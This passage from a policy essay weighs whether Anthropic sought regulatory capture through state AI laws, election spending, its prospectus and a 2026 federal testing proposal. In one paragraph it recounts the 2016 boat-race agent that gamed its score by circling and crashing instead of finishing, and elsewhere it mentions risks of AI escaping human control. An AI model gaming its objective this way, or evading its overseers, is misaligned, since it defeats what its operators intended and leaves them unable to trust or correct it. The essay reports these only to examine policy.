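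To show capture, a critic would need evidence that a company used the funder to obtain a policy, or that the funder chose its grants to protect its investment. The first could happen even if the people receiving the money were honest. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can back people whose sincere beliefs already suit them, instead of paying anyone to change their mind. This is Yandle's coalition of bootleggers and Baptists, with the bootlegger paying the Baptist's expenses. But the grants Politico listed came from a philanthropy whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, not from Anthropic itself.

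### How companies influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out how companies were trying to shape American policy on general-purpose AI. Two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and other researchers, and six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The other four were with policy experts in the EU and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence, invited additions, and asked which channels mattered most at the time. The most common answers were as follows:

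| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Arguing that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that depend on companies for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its models |
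| Status | 7 | Politicians deferring to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles or co-hosting media events |

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One of the two said AI developers had not yet succeeded commercially and so were not trying to protect a market. This reason is out of date, since Mowshowitz now describes Anthropic as profitable. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant to companies facing "billion-dollar training runs".

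The former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because complying would cost it little more while its competitors would have to catch up. Critics attribute a similar motive to frontier labs. Some experts also worried that voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's, were setting the agenda for regulation.

Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. They named 14 goals that regulation should serve, which shows how hard it would be to agree on the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some people who allege capture, citing statements by Andreessen and LeCun as examples of accusations that seemed self-serving.

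The numbers in the table show how many interviews identified a channel as important, not how much influence companies gained through it. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it, and the sample was small and not random. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which paid for the study with gifts from its supporters, so critics of Open Philanthropy could object that the research came from inside the network they distrust. The study covered only corporate influence, so it can't show whether philanthropists had more or less.

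Other evidence also suggests that companies have more lobbying power than their critics. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them. A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence. It identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and compared the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can show that companies used a method, but they rarely show that it changed a policy.

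### The 2026 elections

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, put their total spending at $79 million. There were two main networks, which Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes:

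- Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which gave money to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm.

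Meta set up its own political committees, which concentrate on state elections. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that both sides of the debate over AI rules were spending on the midterms.

The largest fight between the two networks was over the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not clearly share the network's views.

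In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge (2026) found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules. Skaggs had asked Open Philanthropy for the same openness about money three years earlier.

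Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most Republicans supported by either network in close races lost. Public First, which has an AI company among its main backers, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

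The elections are weak evidence of what voters think about catastrophic risk. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many Republicans would probably have lost whatever their position on AI. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. Those votes showed their view of the industry more directly, but people can object to a data centre for reasons unrelated to human extinction.

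Counts of wins and losses can also mislead. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. But crypto committees accounted for about two-thirds of the two industries' combined spending. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), these committees achieved a high overall success rate by spending fairly small sums supporting many candidates who were almost certain to win. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

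Campaign money can influence a legislature even when the candidates it supports lose, because politicians may avoid proposing a bill that would draw millions of dollars in attack ads. White thinks much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from this fear, and that the industry's losses in 2026 have weakened that power. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees reported a similar effect in AI policy, saying that when a16z announced in 2023 that it would support like-minded candidates and oppose others, many elected officials took this to mean that it was against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

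Anthropic's gift is better evidence that it wants regulation than any of its public statements, because the money could help elect people who would pass binding rules. The gift therefore counts towards the proof of intent and action that Carpenter and Moss require. But it does not show that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt the public or burden its rivals more than itself. Andreessen and Horowitz's gifts are equally good evidence that the two men want fewer rules, and they too have investments that the outcome could affect.

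### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, eight days before the elections, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public share offering. A company must warn investors in its prospectus of anything important that could harm the business, and Anthropic listed its own support for regulation among these risks. In passages that Lansing quoted, it wrote that the rules it had advocated could increase its compliance costs, restrict what it developed or released, "or otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". It added that regulators might use its safety disclosures to impose stricter requirements on it than on less transparent companies.

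A rule that slowed Anthropic's growth relative to its competitors would be a poor way to raise their costs, but the company wrote only that a rule could have this effect. Lansing thinks Anthropic was legally bound to tell the whole truth in the prospectus, but this overstates what its list of risks can reveal. Lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one that the company left out. A company is also unlikely to mention in such a list that a rule might help it against its rivals.

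Anthropic's warnings about politics are more informative. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it expected to continue its safety advocacy, and that its views on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas. The company was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry. The prospectus does not establish that Anthropic's safety advocacy caused either dispute.

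Stigler's theory assumes that an industry expects to control its regulator, or at least to get along with it. A company that fears the government will single it out for punishment has less reason to want to give officials more power over AI. It might still hope that elections will bring a friendlier government, and its gift to Public First Action would make sense as a way to get one.

Anthropic may also benefit from asking for regulation that never arrives. Lansing argues that the company's openness about danger makes it look trustworthy to a suspicious public. Newcomer and Dotan (2026) think that its call for regulation is good marketing because it is sincere. Such benefits are a reason to be careful about taking the company's statements at face value, but they are not regulatory capture, because they don't depend on policy changing.

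In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned these risks only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Some critics of the 2023 extinction statement suspected that AI companies talked about catastrophe mainly to attract investment. If that were Anthropic's motive, it would have had good reason to emphasize the danger in a document written for investors.

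## The 2025 accusation against Anthropic and the state transparency laws

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed its lighter successor, SB 53. This transparency law requires developers to publish safety procedures and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval to release a model. Two weeks later, White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic, the only large developer that had backed the law, of seeking regulatory capture.

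### The exchange of October 2025

The dispute began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave as a talk in Berkeley and then published on 13 October. The essay compares people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI find "true creatures", powerful and hard to predict. Clark was optimistic about how far the technology would go and also "deeply afraid".

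Clark was afraid partly because AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. In 2016, he and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It scored more points by circling in the middle of the course, crashing and catching fire, than by finishing. Clark was also afraid because AI systems had started to write some of the code for their successors.

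His policy advice was modest. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public, and he urged people to force the companies to publish data on issues that worried the public, such as job losses, users' mental health or AI systems with the wrong goals. He did not mention SB 53 or any other bill.

Sacks, a venture capitalist, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

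Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared transparency rules to food and medicine labels, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would be good for the whole industry. Sacks then said Anthropic had set out to present itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025).

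Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic, calling it "one of the good guys". He disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Elon Musk, whose company xAI was missing from Hoffman's list of responsible developers, endorsed Sacks in one word. Both men had money at stake, so their support is weak evidence for either side.

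Amodei (2025) gave the company's formal answer on 21 October, after Hoffman's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed Anthropic's agreements with the administration, including a $200 million defence contract, and quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly. He preferred a single federal standard to many state laws, and said that Anthropic had opposed only one proposal in the president's main budget bill, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He also wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption.

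Amodei argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This is a good argument about start-ups that buy from Anthropic, but not about those that hope to compete with it.

Sacks's post makes three checkable claims: that Anthropic caused the wave of state bills, that the resulting laws hurt start-ups, and that the company used fear to get them. All three depend partly on what the laws require.

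### What the state laws require, and of whom

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

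The law has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a big company from avoiding the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

| Duty under SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue of $500 million or less | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue over $500 million |
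|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new model, covering matters such as its languages and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
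| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Amodei has therefore overstated the exemption. In August 2026 Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture on the *All-In* podcast (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Amodei replied on X that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost, and gave SB 53's revenue threshold as $500 million. A company with far less revenue than that still has the four duties in the upper part of the table if it trains a model above the compute threshold,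 though it escapes the heavier duties and the civil penalties.

The mistake has little practical effect, but it concerns the companies that matter most to the argument. A developer that can pay for 10²⁶ FLOP but has little revenue is probably a well-funded newcomer, the kind of challenger that a company seeking an entry barrier would want to stop. SB 53 requires such a developer to publish a short report, which many companies would do anyway. The act sets no fine for failing to publish it, although employees can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees.

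SB 53 leaves even the largest developers much freedom. It specifies which subjects their safety frameworks must cover, such as how they test for dangerous capabilities and protect their model weights, but sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A company can violate the law by breaking its own framework, which gives the framework some force but also gives the company a reason to promise little.

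New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it quickly. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the original version would have made companies warn regulators of possible risks before a disaster, while the industry-friendly revision of 2026 requires them to report only incidents. The state also dropped a requirement for independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended act as following the same legal template as SB 53, with closely matching definitions, thresholds and duties.

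Illinois followed the template too but restored the audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have kept to their own frameworks. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties.

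### Did Anthropic cause the state bills?

By May 2025, state legislators had proposed more than 600 AI bills that year. Anthropic could not have been behind most of them, and many covered subjects, such as deepfakes, that have little to do with catastrophic risk. The claim is more plausible if "frenzy" refers only to the laws on frontier models.

Scott Wiener proposed SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). He had already written the much stricter SB 1047, so he did not need Anthropic to give him the idea. The bill's three sponsors were Economic Security California Action and two groups that campaign on AI policy, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

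Much of the final content came from a group of experts Newsom had convened after his veto, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their June 2025 report recommended publishing safety practices, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will become its first chief global affairs officer. The later appointment does not show that Anthropic influenced the report, which had two other leaders, though critics can fairly ask about an adviser who helps design a law and then takes a job with a company it covers.

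Anthropic endorsed SB 53 late, after the Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none in May. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists 48 supporters as of 9 September, but not Anthropic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing two days later, lists Anthropic as a supporter.

The 48 supporters included more than a dozen groups concerned with AI risk, such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute. Sacks's allies would count many of these as part of Anthropic's circle. But the list also included the California Democratic Party, the state's labour federation, the University of California and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. These four have their own reasons to want AI companies regulated, and none depends on Anthropic's success.

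SB 53's opponents were mainly business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Business Software Alliance and TechNet, which Anthropic had belonged to during the fight over SB 1047. Nolan describes Anthropic as the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* asked California to let companies follow federal and global safety guidelines instead of adding its own rules. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

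Anthropic's public support may have mattered more than its late date suggests. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's first bill, and it probably helped that a leading developer now said it could comply with the second. If Amodei's account of the revenue exemption is correct, Anthropic had also influenced the bill's text before endorsing it. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident and leaves contractors out of its whistleblower protection. Anthropic had asked for both provisions in SB 1047 in 2024, and the legislature had refused.

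Other companies influenced the text as well. According to the Assembly committee, legislators answered the bill's opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. If industry pressure directed this law away from the public interest, the evidence points more to companies weakening it than to Anthropic strengthening it against rivals. There were good reasons for some of the changes. For example, few firms yet knew how to audit AI developers.

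The same is true of New York, where *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the audit requirement to months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. It reports that the technology lobby fought SB 315 fiercely in Illinois, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the fight. The Daily Herald names Anthropic among those whose concerns led to amendments on who could act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect confidential information. Anthropic therefore helped shape this law too, though both chambers supported it almost unanimously.

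The best evidence that Anthropic helped the states is its opposition to the federal moratorium, which would have kept all of these laws from taking effect for a decade. But many other organizations also opposed the moratorium, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1, so Anthropic is very unlikely to have decided the result.

Anthropic was an important supporter of these laws and helped write some of their details, but calling it "principally responsible" ignores the legislators, campaigners and unions who wanted more than Anthropic did.

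### What the laws cost a start-up

The two parts of Sacks's complaint apply to different bills. Some of the 600 proposals might well have burdened small companies, but Anthropic had little to do with most of them. The laws it supported impose nearly all their duties on a few of the richest developers.

A company's cost of complying with SB 53 can be roughly estimated from the state's cost of enforcing it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses estimated the cost to the state but not the cost to companies. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on outside consultants and eight staff, including lawyers and analysts, to review reports and enforce the law. A company would need similar people to write the reports, so the same sum can serve as an estimate of a large frontier developer's yearly cost. Suppose a developer with only the basic duties spends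 a quarter as much.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Assumed yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its August 2026 rate of sales | $65 billion | $2 million | 0.003% |
| Developer just above the revenue threshold | $600 million | $2 million | 0.33% |
| Developer just below it | $450 million | $500,000 | 0.11% |
| New developer with a frontier model and few customers | $20 million | $500,000 | 2.5% |
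| Start-up that builds on another company's model | $5 million | None | 0% |

The revenue figure for Anthropic comes from a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, and the other figures are invented. The assumed costs could easily be several times too high or too low. They cover paperwork and legal advice but not safety testing, which Anthropic says it and other leading developers already do.

On these figures, the share of revenue spent on compliance is about a hundred times as large for the developer just above the threshold as for Anthropic. The law is therefore an entry barrier in the strict sense, but a very low one. If the true cost were ten times as high, the smaller developer would pay 3.3 per cent of its revenue, which would reduce its profits but rarely drive it out of the market.

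Measuring compliance costs against revenue also overstates the burden on the new developer. A company that has just spent $100 million on training would pay 0.5 per cent of that amount for a year of basic compliance. Investors willing to fund the computing power are unlikely to refuse to pay for the report.

The start-up in the last row has no obligations under SB 53, even if it fine-tunes its supplier's model. On the most natural reading of the definition, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it uses 10²⁶ FLOP of computing power itself. The start-up might still pay through higher prices. If it spent $1 million a year on Anthropic's models and Anthropic passed on the whole cost of compliance, the start-up's bill would rise by about $31.

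Open-weight developers also have less to fear from SB 53 than they had from SB 1047. SB 53 does not require them to be able to shut down a model or to monitor downloaded copies, and they have to report an incident only after discovering it. The law should therefore not deprive start-ups of the free models they depend on.

Salop and Scheffman's model suggests that Anthropic would gain little by imposing these costs. A fixed expense of $2 million does not raise the cost of each additional sale, so a rival that stays in the market has little reason to sell less or charge more. Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, are also large enough to pay it easily.

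*More on SB 53*, a critical commentary on the bill, argues that lawsuits could be the main expense. The act requires large developers to share anonymous staff complaints with their officers and directors every quarter. This would create a written record lawyers could use to accuse directors of ignoring a danger, and companies might respond with defensive paperwork instead of better safety. The objection is reasonable, and the legislature could have met it by protecting these records from use in unrelated lawsuits. But only companies with revenue above $500 million have to keep them, so the objection does little to support the claim about start-ups.

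### When smaller companies come under the law

An exemption based on revenue protects a company only while it stays small, and AI companies can grow quickly. Anthropic's sales rose from a yearly rate of $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. Losing the exemption is a mild problem under SB 53, because a developer takes on the heavier duties only after a calendar year in which it earned more than $500 million. By then it has had some time to prepare and has the money to comply.

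The compute threshold is a greater difficulty because it stays at 10²⁶ FLOP even as computing gets cheaper. Suppose that a training run of this size costs $100 million today and that the price of computing halves every two years. The same run would cost $25 million in four years. A start-up with $30 million to spend could then afford it and would come under the law, even though its model might be far behind the best. Basic compliance, at $500,000 a year, would equal 2 per cent of its training cost.

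This is Ball's objection to fixed thresholds, and SB 53 is more open to it than SB 1047 was because it has no minimum training cost. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update its scope by regulation, but only to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier. To satisfy opponents, the legislature removed this power and told the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year from 2027. As a result, no official can extend the law to more companies or raise the threshold to exempt them.

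Illinois's audits may produce a larger gap between big and small developers. If an audit costs $1 million, the developer with $600 million in revenue would spend a further 0.17 per cent of it, while Anthropic would spend a much smaller share. A shortage of qualified auditors could widen the gap, since the largest developers would find it easiest to hire them. The state's own fees should do less harm to smaller companies, because the act makes those fees proportional.

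Some opponents worry less about the present laws than about what may follow. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies opposed SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope, even though it was more modest than SB 1047. The legislature gave this worry some support when it wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that this might require another law. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for federal rules would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, though only for companies with large revenues or research budgets.

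A later law could turn a small burden into a serious one, and expanding an existing agency or rulebook is easier than creating a new one. This is a reason to watch the thresholds in future bills, but it does not show that the existing thresholds have damaged start-ups. Kahn accepts that large companies usually comply with rules more easily, but points out that San Francisco regulates all its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

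### Was the fear a tactic?

Clark's essay could not have helped to pass SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks before. It could still have been useful elsewhere, since Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act and Anthropic also wanted a federal transparency standard. Clark's remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" shows that he had thought about how fear changes politics, and a sceptic might cite it. In context, he was predicting a crisis and arguing that governments should collect information beforehand so that they could respond well.

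The boat race is better evidence of what Clark believed, because he and Amodei described it publicly in 2016, about five years before they helped found Anthropic and long before it had competitors to exclude. As with Altman's 2015 blog posts, the early date suggests that the fear was sincere, but it does not rule out that the fear was also useful.

Clark's essay praised Anthropic's newest model as excellent at coding and, a few lines later, described signs that it was aware of its situation. This was useful to Anthropic, since a reader could take both as proof of a powerful product. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Anthropic was hypocritical to voice such fear while raising and spending billions to advance the technology. It also asked whether Sacks, who came from technology investing himself, was in a position to accuse anyone else of regulatory capture.

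In his answer to Sacks, Clark gave a more specific commercial reason for supporting transparency laws. He said he wanted to avoid the reactive, restrictive regulation that the nuclear industry had faced. A company may accept a light rule now because it expects a much harsher one after an accident. This motive is self-interested, but avoiding the harsher rule would benefit start-ups as well as large developers. The public might gain from having some rules early, or might lose if a weak law removes the pressure for a stronger one.

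Anthropic may also have wanted to bind its large competitors, a motive similar to one a former congressional staffer had described to Wei and colleagues. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law would formalize practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. Because the others had similar policies, the immediate advantage was small. But SB 53 makes it harder for any of them to drop a voluntary policy when a rival releases a better model. That would help protect Anthropic from being undercut by a less careful company, and it would also make the public safer if the policies work.

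Critics have since extended the accusation beyond transparency. In the Washington Examiner's *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), Jon Decker of the advocacy group American Commitment wrote that Anthropic was trying to "pull the ladder up" behind it by supporting new liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. The complaint about liability does not fit SB 53, which creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

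Chip export limits fit the theory of raising rivals' costs much better than SB 53 does. They cost Anthropic almost nothing, since it does not sell chips, and they slow Chinese developers, whose cheap open-weight models compete with Anthropic's. But they do not stop an American start-up from buying chips, and national security hawks also support them.

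## Anthropic's 2026 testing proposal and draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to stop the release of a dangerous AI model, which none of the state laws it had supported provides. Three years earlier Jack Clark had opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic was a small company then, but by 2026 it was one of the leading AI companies, which gave critics a new reason to suspect its motives. In October Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, and this time safety campaigners accused the company of asking for too little.

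### The June proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei attributed the change to new evidence. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed useless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up most of the work. It therefore supported transparency laws first, hoping they would produce the evidence for stricter ones. Amodei thought that evidence had now arrived, above all with Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. According to a summary Anthropic published under the same title, the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

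Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over AI systems;
- automated research and development that could speed up the other three.

If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

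Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules only for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish their test results, a safety framework and, every six months, a report on the risks of their models. An independent evaluator would publicly review each report. Penalties would grow with the company's worldwide revenue.

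Anthropic offered lawmakers several options for giving an agency the power to block models. The agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then impose fines, forbid further releases until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court and forbid it from acting on its own opinion of the danger.

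Anthropic's framework is milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the regulator has certified its design, but a developer under the framework could release a model without waiting for approval. The plan was therefore less strict than the licensing Altman had requested in 2023. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said it still went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

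### Open models and the cost of testing

Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, made that accusation in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, July 2026). He compared the plan to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. He argued that only rich companies could afford independent tests, and only a company of Anthropic's size could employ enough people to follow complex rules. Limits on open-weight models, he said, would then remove the cheap alternatives and force businesses to buy access to a closed model such as Claude. Miller noted that Amodei had told the Senate open-source AI was on "a very dangerous path". The commentator Arnaud Bertrand had summed up Amodei's position as a plea to legislators to ban his competition.

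Miller's example of a company that could not cope was a start-up with ten employees, but such a start-up would meet neither of the financial conditions and so would have no duties. If tests, evaluators and reports cost a covered developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2026 rate of $65 billion a year. For a developer that earns $600 million, it would be 3.3 per cent, a much larger share but one the company could pay.

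The framework is harder on well-funded newcomers. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenue, whereas Anthropic's plan would also cover a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research, even if it sells nothing. A start-up probably has to spend that much to seriously challenge Anthropic. The assumed $20 million would be at most 2 per cent of its research budget, so the cost alone would not stop it.

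Open-weight developers have a better case. Anthropic's framework contains no separate rule for them, but three of its provisions would work against them:

- The agency could act if a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk even with its safeguards active. A closed model might pass because its safeguards block dangerous requests, while an equally capable open one failed because anyone can remove them.
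- A covered developer would have to protect its model weights from theft, a duty that makes little sense for a company that gives them away.
- The agency could order a developer to restrict a model already in use, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

The financial conditions would exempt small open-weight developers from these rules, but not Meta. This revives the fear from the SB 1047 debate that start-ups would lose access to free models. As was true then, many of them could turn to Chinese models instead of buying from Anthropic.

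The unequal treatment does not reveal Anthropic's motive either. If removable safeguards make an open model more dangerous, a regulator who cared only about safety would also treat it more strictly. A critic would have to show that the extra danger is small, or that some other rule would protect the public equally well and harm open models less.

### Amodei's reply to Gavin Baker

In August the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker thought Anthropic wanted to decide, together with the government, who could use very powerful AI. According to Kahn, Anthropic's head of communications called the story "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself.

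Amodei replied on X to the broader accusation. He rejected the idea that AI must either be regulated and end up in a few hands or be spread widely. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power with or without rules because the best models need enormous computing power, and that open weights help only a little because people still need chips to run them. He said fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

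He also wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. He cited the exemptions in the two California bills and the testing that Anthropic had recommended to the White House and to CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. Under that recommendation, frontier models would face more rigorous tests than other models.

Amodei is right that lighter tests for followers would help them catch up. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in January and a rival finishes an equally good one in July. If each model spends two months in testing before release, Anthropic keeps its six-month lead. If the rival's model needs only two weeks of tests, because better models exist by then, the lead shrinks to four and a half months. In general, the lead shrinks by however much less time the rival's model spends in testing. But a rival that tried to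 overtake Anthropic would have the frontier model, so it would face the longer test.

Even the help for followers depends on which of Anthropic's proposals becomes law. The June framework would hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. This would protect companies from favouritism, but the January and July models would be delayed equally, so only companies below the financial thresholds would gain on the leader.

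Amodei supported the administration's reported plan to test open-weight models as they came closer to the frontier. Weaker open models would be exempt. But testing would start when an open model was nearly as good as Claude, which is also when it would take the most business from Anthropic.

Amodei also welcomed Demis Hassabis's suggestion of a body like FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Stigler would have expected the largest firms to run such a body for their own benefit. Their ability to do so would depend on who chose its board and paid its staff, which a revenue threshold does not determine.

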